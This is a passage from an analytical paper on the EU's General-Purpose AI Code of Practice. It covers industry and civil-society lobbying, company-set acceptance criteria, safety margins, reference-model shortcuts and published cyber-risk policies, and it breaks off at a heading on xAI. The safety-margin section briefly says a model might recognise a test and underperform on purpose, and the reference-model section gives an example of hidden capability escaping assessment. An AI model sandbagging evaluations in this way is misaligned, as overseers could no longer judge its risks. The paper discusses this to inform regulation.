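*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a five-page paper, is one of the fullest public accounts of what a large provider wanted. The paper is unsigned, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the federal economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The drafters' deadline for comments had passed nine days earlier, but member states' representatives on the AI Board still had to approve the code. Microsoft had sent the ministry three other papers on the AI Act since December 2024.

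The third draft required providers to have independent experts assess their models. Microsoft wanted the code merely to encourage this, and only if a model posed more risk than existing ones, its provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. It argued that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that the science of evaluating models is young, and that few outsiders are qualified to do it.

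This request would have affected the acceptance criteria indirectly. A company that set its own limit and did all its own testing might have had no outside check on either until the AI Office read its Model Report.

Microsoft also wanted to abolish the "adequacy assessment" of each model. It would have required companies to send the AI Office their capability forecasts, expected risks and mitigation plans four weeks after notifying it of a model. Most models would still have been in training at that point, and Microsoft said such early information would be incomplete and misleading. It also wanted to report only confirmed serious incidents, not near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so without them analysts would have even less data for estimating rare harms.

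Microsoft argued that harmful manipulation belonged on the optional list of risks because it depends on the product built around a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. This is the closest Microsoft's paper comes to discussing acceptance criteria, since a company can hardly define measurable risk tiers for manipulation without a way to measure it.

In the paper, Microsoft does not object to tiers, risk indicators or numerical estimates, or ask for the freedom to set acceptance criteria, which the third draft already gave companies. The paper is detailed enough to include an objection to PhD requirements for evaluation staff, so the lack of one to numerical estimates suggests that they did not trouble the company. But Microsoft's complaint about immature science would apply at least as well to probabilities of harm, and the company could have made that point in a workshop.

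### Where other providers agreed and differed

Meta and Google also wrote papers, which they kept confidential. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl, quotes from some of them. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act. They also asked the drafters, in identical words, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk.

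None of the passages Corporate Europe Observatory quotes is about tiers or numbers. A source at an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but had resisted far more strongly on copyright.

The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, took a position close to Microsoft's. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco opposes compulsory external assessment, arguing that it goes beyond the Act and could expose trade secrets. It welcomes the narrower focus on risks from high-impact capabilities, notes that some risks are difficult to assess, and asks for a more precise definition of harmful manipulation. Like Microsoft's paper, eco's does not mention tiers or numerical estimates. Microsoft's register entry lists eco among the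 50 organisations it belongs to, so the two papers are not independent evidence of what the industry wanted.

Other associations made more general requests. Before drafting began, a paper for the technology association CCIA called for legal certainty and consistency with emerging international approaches and standards (CCIA, 2024). The drafters' later aims matched these requests, but Article 56 of the Act had already pointed them in that direction. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient and complained about its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final text appeared, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, praised its flexibility and protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI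 Code of Practice* (2025).

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, disagreed with Microsoft on several points. In its *EU AI Act* (2025), it welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent. It also praised the scientific grounding of Measure II.4.1, which contained the preference for numbers, but did not comment on that preference. While Microsoft and eco worried about trade secrets, Hugging Face wanted companies to publish more about their models and share more of their evaluations.

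It objected mainly to three of the four compulsory risks. It accepted the fourth, cyber offence, for which companies can describe and measure plausible harms. It wanted the drafters to move the other three to the optional list, at least until the next review, because it saw no scientific consensus on how to assess them. It argued that large companies could produce some sort of evidence about loss of control, but that small developers that rely on open, collaborative research could not.

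Providers therefore did not have a single position on the code, and there is little sign of a common campaign against numbers. Microsoft, Google and Meta could not speak for OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, so a claim about what "the providers" wanted on tiers or estimates would also need evidence from the latter three.

### Objections to the choice of risks

Many civil society groups thought the drafters had chosen the wrong risks. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over existing harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). This objection is partly about probability, and requiring companies to estimate the likelihood of a loss of control would at least give the organisation's supporters and critics a figure to debate.

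The dispute grew in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that a company's acceptance criteria for each compulsory risk had to include an unacceptable tier, which CDT welcomed as a red line. For these risks, the company also had to identify a process for deciding not to release a model whose safeguards were insufficient. Neither requirement applied to an optional risk unless the company selected that risk.

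The drafters had reasoned that systemic risks must arise from a model's high-impact capabilities. CDT replied that a model's reach matters too, and that some discrimination grows with capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. This weakens the assumption that capability tiers could never be useful for discrimination, but it doesn't show how to define such a tier, since a company would still have to measure a model's prejudice separately from its understanding of the dialect.

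5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected more broadly to company discretion. Its signatories included The Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Pour Demain and several academics. They argued that the third draft had turned an investigation of risks into an optional selection by the companies. External assessors would not correct the selection, they said, because they would examine only the risks the company had identified.

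The letter contains no request for a numerical limit or for a regulator to set the acceptance criteria. But its argument also applies to those criteria, because a strict limit on cyberattacks does nothing about discrimination if the company never assesses it.

Some of these groups also rejected Microsoft's argument that many risks belong to the products built on a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. The comparison works for defects that carry over from the engine to every car, but less well for a risk like manipulation, which may depend heavily on how another company designs its chatbot.

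### Support for stricter limits

A smaller group commented on the form of the criteria. The Association for Computing Machinery's European technology policy committee (ACM Europe TPC) said of the second draft that risk tiers should follow established practice in operational and cyber risk management. It wanted guidance to consider both the probability and the impact of a risk, and suggested that the code could include a simple grid combining them. This grid would have been a risk matrix, with the usual defects of one, but it would have tied the tiers to probability as well as severity.

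SaferAI was surprisingly content with the final code, given that its own framework starts from a risk tolerance that regulators should ideally set. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in a talk that the code had "largely improved upon" that framework (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). He expected the acceptance rules to change little because they mostly generalised what companies were already doing, but he welcomed that they allowed quantitative limits.

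Campos considered the requirement to estimate risk more important. He imagined a company telling the AI Office that, with its planned safeguards, the chance of someone misusing a model to kill more than 1,000 people was between 1 and 10 percent. Some companies had probably made such estimates internally, he said, but none published them "for PR reasons". This motive for disliking numbers is more convincing than any in the industry papers. A company would frighten its customers by publishing that range but might attract no attention if it called the same risk "moderate".

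Henry Papadatos, a co-author of SaferAI's framework, was more critical of companies' freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he argued that future regulation should work towards explicit limits like those in aviation, but he accepted that regulators would currently struggle to define them for every AI risk. So even supporters of numerical limits did not attack the drafters for leaving them out of this code.

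### What the drafters said and did

According to the joint letter, the drafters' explainer for the third draft presented its approach as a way to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a kind of framework that "many companies are already using". It cited nine safety policies, by Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The drafters therefore named company policies as a model during the drafting, which is stronger evidence of those policies' influence than their similarities to the code's tiers.

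The signatories of the 5Rights Foundation letter replied that only one of the nine policies meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code based on the companies' policies was likely to leave out any risk the companies had left out. The signatories also claimed that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to cut the code down so that more companies would sign it.

The drafters also gave a legal reason for moving some risks to the optional list. In a passage that CDT quotes, they wrote that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, were better suited to these risks. CDT answered that many of those rules apply only to certain products or very large platforms, and would not cover every provider of a general-purpose model.

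The drafters' notes on individual changes are less helpful for tracing influence because they refer to "stakeholders" without identifying them. For example, the notes support the claim that feedback led the drafters to limit compulsory tiers to selected risks, but not the claim that providers were responsible. The table compares some of the documented requests with what happened to the text.

| Request | Made by | Result | Evidence of influence |
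|---|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination an optional risk | Google and Microsoft | Third draft did so | Timing, though the drafters gave other reasons |
| Drop adequacy assessments of each model | Microsoft | Final text dropped them | Timing only |
| Make external assessment optional | Microsoft, eco | Final text kept the duty, with exceptions | None, as the request failed |
| Take manipulation off the compulsory list | Microsoft, Hugging Face | Final text kept it on the list | None, as the request failed |
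| Give fundamental rights more weight | CDT, 5Rights Foundation | Final text lists them among risks to consider | Timing only |
| Drop the preference for numbers | Neither Microsoft nor eco | Final text dropped it | None |

Companies may well have had more influence than the table suggests. The final text left out the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had contained. Campos suspected pressure from one of the biggest companies but said he was not sure. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a review for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) concluded that the drafters had made significant concessions, particularly in the final few months.

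The final code's Safety and Security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so even companies that won concessions on the drafts may face more duties than before.

No draft of the code contained a numerical limit, so the record does not support the common summary that the drafters wanted such limits and the providers blocked them. Companies that objected to reporting near misses would surely have objected to a numerical limit as well. People who repeat the summary may be confusing limits with the numerical *estimates* favoured in the third draft, or with the performance indicators in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some of which the drafters described as quantitative.

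### Unequal access to the drafters

Providers could have asked for changes orally, in workshops. The European Commission scheduled a separate workshop for them in the week of 20 January 2025, and in the preface to the third draft the drafters listed provider workshops among their sources of feedback. Campos counted more than ten such workshops over the whole process and saw them as a way to hear from companies in a mainly expert-driven project.

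Corporate Europe Observatory reported that US companies made up nearly half of those invited, and that the Commission did not share the minutes with other participants, although it had committed to do so. About 350 other organisations had to rely on working groups and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the drafters should answer. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

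Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because providers were a small minority in the large meetings but had the drafters' attention in the small ones. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

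Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text in the final months. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become less transparent around the third draft. The two reviewers still judged that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully.

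The investigators also questioned the role of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, three consultants that supported the AI Office. Wavestone had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and the Centre's paying members included large technology companies. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written feedback for the drafters. That work could influence which comments the drafters noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

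The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators' questions when Corporate Europe Observatory published its report on 30 April 2025. In June, *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) reported that the two groups accused the Commission of failing to respond to their concerns. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, Euronews, 2025) reported that the groups had complained about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

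This evidence shows that companies had unequal access, but not what those with access said about acceptance criteria. The minutes of the provider workshops would be the best place to look for a request to drop the preference for numbers.

### Who should set the limit

The best reason to let companies set their own criteria is that they know their models best. They see the training methods, test results and patterns of use, much of which a regulator would learn late or not at all. eco used this argument to defend internal testing, and added that companies have their own interest in minimising risk.

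A company that knows its model well can better estimate the model's risk, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much risk other people should have to bear. In aviation, the regulator sets that limit. Papadatos notes that the US regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one for every 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers then use their knowledge of the aircraft to show that it meets the limit. AI companies could do the same if the EU gave them a limit and a reliable method for showing that their models meet it, but neither exists yet.

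Companies can also revise their criteria faster than a regulator can. Campos praised the code for setting goals and letting companies find better ways to reach them. But a limit on harm needs less revision than a list of dangerous capabilities, because an attack that kills 1,000 people is just as bad whichever generation of model the attackers used. The need to adapt is therefore a good reason to let companies define capability tiers, but a weak reason to let them decide how much harm is acceptable.

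A company that sets its own limit on acceptable risk has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from releasing the model while outsiders bear most of the risk. Hugging Face, itself a developer, warned against letting developers define "harmful manipulation" when their commercial interests might conflict with public health.

Campos gives an example from Anthropic, which he considered the best company overall on safety policy. He said that ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company removed insider threats from the security standard the model had to meet. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos thought this was probably part of the reason, but suspected the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. An outsider cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

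Defenders of the code can answer that it limits this kind of discretion. A company has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, bring in external evaluators in most cases, and publish a summary of its Framework where necessary. These checks make it harder for a company to defend a criterion it has obviously fitted to its next product. They are less effective against a criterion that was lax from the start, because the AI Office has no public limit to compare it with.

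A public limit would also make companies easier to compare. Campos complained that each company chose its own set of risks, and that hardly any besides Meta published the scenarios behind their thresholds. Common scenarios and test methods would solve much of this problem without a common limit.

Public authorities are under pressure too. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Euronews reported, and 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models. A regulator that chose a number under that pressure might choose a lax one, which companies could then cite as official approval. But the public could at least see and challenge that number, while a company may share the details of its own criteria only with the AI Office.

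On balance, the case for a public limit on harm is stronger, provided that companies still translate it into capabilities. But a voluntary code was a poor place to introduce such a limit, because any company that disliked it could have refused to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory.

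## From comparison to decision

Because each company sets its own limit, the code's effect depends heavily on how strictly the company has to apply that limit. In the third draft, a company's comparison of its model with its criteria only had to "inform" the decision to go ahead. In the final code, a company may go ahead only if the model meets its criteria. The company must also leave room for error and judge the model's risks together as well as one by one. A separate rule reduces the work for models that resemble earlier ones, which could let a mistake about one model affect its successors.

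### The safety margin

Samwald and colleagues want the safety margin in Measure 4.1 to cover uncertainty about the assessment, the safeguards and the sources of the risk. For example, a model may become more capable after its assessment, and testers may fail to draw out everything it can do ("under-elicitation" in the code).

Suppose a company's tier for cyber offence begins at a score of 80 out of 100 on a hacking test. The company thinks that its testers may have missed up to 10 points of a model's ability and that better tools could add 5 points after release. It therefore treats any model that scores 65 or more as having reached the tier. A model that scores 68 might be capable of 78, and of 83 with better tools.

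The company added its two allowances, as if both errors were as large as they could be. This is the safer choice because missed abilities and later improvements both raise the true figure, so they cannot cancel each other out. If the company instead treated them as independent random errors, it could take the square root of the sum of the squared allowances, which is about 11 points, and act at 69. The model that scored 68 would then pass.

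The figure of 65 does not account for failing safeguards, because such failures do not change the model's score. Suppose the company would sell a model in the tier only with a filter that stops 99 percent of criminal requests. If attackers found a trick that reduced this to 90 percent, ten times as many requests would get through. The company needs a separate margin for the filter, and could ask whether the risk would still be acceptable if the filter stopped only 90 percent.

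The company chooses both the tier and the margin. A tier at 80 with a margin of 15 has the same effect as a tier at 70 with a margin of 5. The AI Office has to look at both, because a wide margin gives little protection if the tier is set too high.

Engineers use safety factors for a similar purpose. A manufacturer of lifting chains can pull samples until they break. If they break at about 10 tonnes, it might rate the chain for 2 tonnes, a safety factor of five. The factor allows for wear, jolts and weak links, and the manufacturer can check it against test records and past accidents.

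AI companies have no comparable way to test a model to destruction. A high score shows that the model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to find it. The model might recognise the test and do badly on purpose, and the code requires companies to use testing techniques that make this less likely. A company that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none must also account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

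The closest thing to failure data in Measure 4.1 is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the company retested five older models with newer methods and their scores rose by 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 points, an allowance of 10 would have some basis. But five models is a small sample, and the next model might be better at hiding what it can do.

The margin comes from two measures in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Measure 4.3, companies were to explain why their safeguards would make an unacceptable risk acceptable, "accounting for a margin of safety". Measure 10.10 called for a "considerable" margin to cover missed abilities, improvements after release and general uncertainty in the evidence. Neither measure cites an outside source for the margin.

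In the third draft, the drafters kept the two margins separate and, where possible, preferred numerical margins for tests, such as a percentage. They said at the time that safety margins were still a developing practice. In the final text, they combined the two margins in Measure 4.1 and dropped the preference for numbers, as they did for risk estimates. The margin now has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", with no suggested size.

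### Each risk and the overall risk

The final code requires signatories to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk. The corresponding measures of the second and third drafts contain no such requirement.

A company might reasonably accept each of the four specified risks but reject their total. Suppose it would accept a yearly chance of disaster of up to 3 percent for each risk and estimates each at 2 percent, so all four pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 percent. If a single event, such as the theft of the model, would set off all four, the chance could be as low as 2 percent, but the disasters would then happen together.

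Few companies are likely to have such figures for every risk, and they cannot add up capability tiers instead, because tier numbers only give an order. The step from tier 1 to tier 2 might represent a much larger increase in danger for biological weapons than for cyber offence. A model at tier 2 for cyber offence and tier 1 for manipulation does not have an overall risk of 3, and it may be more or less dangerous than a model with the two tiers reversed.

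Abilities can also reinforce each other. A model that finds software flaws and writes persuasive messages could help a gang trick an employee into granting access, then exploit a flaw the gang could not otherwise have reached. Samwald and colleagues include "compounding or cascading" effects among the characteristics of systemic risks, but give no method for judging the overall risk. A company could write scenarios that involve several abilities at once, or adopt a rule that a model close to two tiers counts as having reached one of them, but it would have to justify its choice.

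EU railway law shows how a common unit helps. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how companies must assess changes to the railway, such as a new signalling system. It defines risk by the frequency of accidents and the severity of the harm. A company may set aside hazards that are too small to justify further safety measures, but it must consider whether their combined risk stays below a defined proportion of the overall risk. If that proportion were 5 percent, the company could set aside ten hazards that each contributed 0.4 percent, but not twenty. An AI company that has only capability tiers cannot do this calculation.

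For the acceptance decision, "the model" generally means all its versions together, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. A company therefore cannot divide a risk among ten versions and accept each one separately. But the measure applies to one model at a time, so it does not require a company with five acceptable models to consider whether the five are acceptable together.

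### When a company may proceed

Measure 4.2 bars a company from developing, using or selling a model with unacceptable risks. The company therefore cannot keep training such a model or use it internally, even if no customer has access to it.

The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. If its model scores 60 during training and gains 3 points a month, it will reach 65 in less than two months. The company cannot wait until the model reaches that score, and has to make sure that the risks will remain acceptable before it continues.

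If the risks are unacceptable, the required responses include withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. This does little about copies that people have already downloaded, so the company's best chance to prevent harm from an open model is before release. The third draft accounted for this with an exception for open models, calling for a plan to stop offering a model only "if not openly released". The final text has no such exception.

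The third draft's weaker verb, "inform", matches Koessler and colleagues' advice on risk thresholds. In practice, the two versions of the code differ less than their verbs suggest. The third draft already required companies to reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level and reassess it before proceeding. But its listed responses were only examples, and one of those for a model already on the market was to "otherwise address the systemic risks". A company reluctant to withdraw a popular model could have used that phrase to justify keeping it on the market.

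The third draft required a company to do more even after it found a risk acceptable. The company had to consider whether the remaining risk called for more safeguards, and to make its best efforts to release the model in stages where necessary. The final text mentions staged access only as an example of a safeguard, and Measure 4.2 requires nothing further of a company whose model meets its criteria. The European Commission uses acceptance criteria in a similar way for railways, where a risk that meets them is low enough that nobody needs to take immediate action to reduce it further.

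Between March and July 2025, the drafters therefore strengthened the consequences of failing the criteria, but a company with lax criteria can comply fully with Measure 4.2 and still release a dangerous model.

### The reasons a company must give

The company makes this decision itself and does not need the AI Office's approval, but Measure 7.2 requires it to explain the decision to the Office in its Model Report. The company must justify its conclusion, list the conditions that would undermine it, and give details of its safety margins. It must also describe how it reached the decision and whether outsiders, such as governments or independent evaluators, influenced it.

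For a model that scored 60 on the hacking test, the company would explain why it allowed 10 points for missed abilities and 5 for improvements. Its list of conditions might include a new tool that adds more than 5 points, or outside testers finding that the company had missed more than 10.

Measure 5.3 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the company's claims about safety. This resembles a safety case, the structured argument that operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous installations write to show that their risks are under control. The measure does not use that term, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

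The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding, though the test results behind them may not arrive until the full report.

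The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example because a condition it listed has occurred, a serious incident has happened, or better tests have cast doubt on the old ones. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

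### Models similar to earlier ones

A company that releases a smaller version of last month's model could learn very little from repeating every test, so Appendix 2 of the code reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model" for each systemic risk.

A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or has passed a full assessment under the code, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A company can use another company's model if it has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

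The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The company's comparison of scores and other characteristics must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

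If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not need independent external evaluators for that risk and does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The company still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable under Measure 4.1, because the exemption does not cover that measure.

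This shortcut narrowed and then widened again during drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* encouraged companies to test a model less if they had another so similar that most AI safety researchers would expect nearly the same risks. Measure II.4.2 of the third draft covered only "safely derived models", which a company had made directly from an earlier model, for instance by fine-tuning or compressing it. The drafters said a broad definition could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

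The final text no longer requires a new model to be derived from its reference model. It also allows reference models that predate the code, whereas the third draft required every original model to go through the code's process. The drafters did not explain either change.

### The railway comparison

Railway companies can also rely on a comparison with a familiar system. ERA's *Risk acceptance principle*, a definition from the EU's railway agency, applies the term to the rules a company uses to conclude that a risk is acceptable. Regulation 402/2013 offers three such principles: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk explicitly. An operator that wants to install a proven type of level crossing on a similar line, for example, can use the existing crossings as its reference system.

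Numbers matter mainly for explicit estimation. The European Commission's (2015) amendment to the regulation introduced numerical design targets for failures of technical systems, which companies may use if they choose this principle. It defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that happens at most once in a billion operating hours. An operator that can rely on a reference system does not have to show that it meets such a figure.

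| | Railway reference system | Safe reference model in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the reference is safe | Proven in use, and would still qualify for approval | On the market before the code, or found acceptable after a full assessment |
| What has to be similar | Functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and other relevant characteristics |
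| Who checks the comparison | An independent assessment body, which may be internal | The company, which justifies it to the AI Office |
| Result | The risks it covers count as acceptable | The company is exempt from some duties |

The railway rule has the stronger effect, since a successful comparison is enough to establish that the risk is acceptable. It also requires better evidence, because the reference system must have a record of safe use under similar conditions. An AI model released before July 2025 may have such a record, but a few years without a disaster provide little evidence about the likelihood of rare ones.

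The similarity does not show that the code's rule came from railway law. Neither Appendix 2 nor the corresponding passages in the earlier drafts cite railway law, and the two texts share little wording beyond "reference", which the third draft did not use in this rule. The drafters said they added the third draft's version to avoid duplicating work, which they could have thought of without railway law.

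### How an early error could spread

A shortcut based on comparison is only as reliable as the first assessment. In the hypothetical chain below, a company fully assesses model A and then compares each new model with the one before it. The company still starts its tier at 80 and still acts at 65.

| Model | Basis of the assessment | Measured score | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full assessment | 56 | 72 |
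| B | Comparison with A | 58 | 74 |
| C | Comparison with B | 60 | 76 |
| D | Comparison with C | 62 | 78 |
| E | Comparison with D | 64 | 80 |

The testers miss 16 points of model A's ability, more than the 10 the company allowed for. The same test misses the same 16 points in every later model. Each model also gains 2 points, which the company dismisses as minor. Model E still scores below 65 but has reached the tier. Independent evaluators might have found the hidden ability, but the company did not have to involve them after model A.

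Appendix 2 probably rules out this chain. A reference model released since the code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix describes models that use the shortcut as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. On this reading, B cannot be a reference for C, and the company must compare every new model with A. It would then struggle to dismiss model E's 8-point gain as minor. But the appendix does not explicitly forbid chains, and a company might argue that B completed everything the code required of it.

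Comparing every model with A would stop the small gains from accumulating, but would not reveal the 16 missing points. The comparison's safety margin might cover them if the company suspected its tests were poor. Otherwise, correcting the error would depend largely on someone discovering it later. If model A then lost its status as a safe reference, the company would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped for the later models. It could not keep selling a model it no longer considered acceptable during those six months, because Measure 4.2 has no grace period.

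Models from before the code are a weaker starting point, since they may never have been assessed to its standard. Their age limits this problem, because a company cannot use a model from early 2025 as the reference for a much more capable one.

The European Commission dealt with accumulating changes more directly in its railway rules. A company deciding whether a change is significant enough for the full risk-management process must consider all recent safety-related changes it judged insignificant. Under a similar rule, the AI company would have had to count the gains of models B, C and D when it assessed model E. Appendix 2 contains no such rule, so the AI Office would have to notice the pattern by comparing successive Model Reports.

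## What signatories wrote as their criteria

How strict the code is in practice depends on the criteria that companies write. The AI Office receives every signatory's Framework, but everyone else must rely mainly on companies' published safety policies, which mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. Two events in 2026 tested Measures 4.1 and 4.2. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development, and OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk.

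### Who signed and what they must publish

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. It did not explain why the list was shorter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI had announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025. xAI has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

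Any provider of general-purpose models can sign the whole code, so a signatory does not necessarily have a model with systemic risk. The signatories of most interest here are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). It had still not signed a year later, when Soares (2026) described the start of enforcement in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Article 55 still applies to Meta if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. Meta doesn't have to use the code's tiers, but CSET (2025) expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission wants from companies that comply another way.

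Signatories have to publish little. According to CSET, a company must publish a summary of its Framework and Model Reports only when its model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California's SB 53 is more demanding and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. METR revised its template in November 2025 so that one document could serve both the code and the Californian law. But a company may keep two documents, so readers of its public policy cannot be sure that the AI Office has received the same criteria.

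### Cyber offence in five public policies

The policies below all date from 2025. Companies revise such documents often, and Anthropic replaced the version shown here in February 2026.

| Company and policy | Level of cyber ability | Figure for probability or damage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practically relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. No probability | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
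| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None in the definition of the level | Release only after an internal body accepts the case that the safeguards are adequate |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | None | No release without appropriate safeguards |
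| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Ratings from low to critical for offensive cyber operations | None | Safeguards at the upper ratings, and a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | No formal threshold, but a commitment to study the ability to enhance or automate destructive attacks | None | Testing, and possibly restricted access |

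OpenAI's figures, the only ones in the table, define which harms are serious enough for its policy to cover. They do not limit the risk that OpenAI accepts. The definition would apply equally to a model that raised the yearly chance of such a harm by 0.01 percent and to one that raised it by 10 percent. OpenAI then judges, without a numerical threshold, whether its safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently.

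Google's level is unusual because it refers to expected harm. To apply it, Google has to consider how many more attacks would happen or how much worse they would be, as well as the model's skills. This makes the level closer to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. But Google gives no figure for "severe", so two careful analysts could agree on the extra damage and still disagree on whether the model had reached the level.

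The levels are also hard to compare. Suppose a model finds valuable flaws in common business software and writes working attacks on them, but only when a trained person guides it. A computing graduate could do real damage with it, so it would probably reach Amazon's threshold. Whether it reached OpenAI's High level would depend on how much of the work counts as automated. For Google, it would depend on how many people might use the model and what they could attack.

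None of the five policies sets a pass mark for its cyber level, whereas METR's template does, with its eight-hour test. Companies usually describe the tests and scores later, in reports on particular models. This lets them improve their tests, but readers of the policy can't predict which result would stop a release. The code requires tiers to be measurable, so a signatory would have to be more specific in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

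Google has the clearest published counterpart to the code's safety margin. It sets an "alert threshold" on its tests below the capability level, so it has time to respond before a later model reaches that level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber offence but not the capability level. Reaching the threshold triggers more testing and preparation. A margin under Measure 4.1 is stricter, because it must be part of the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

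Mistral was not among the nine companies whose policies the drafters cited in March 2025. As a signatory with a model above the Act's computing threshold, it would have to give the AI Office a Framework like the others, whether or not the document was made public.

### xAI's response rates

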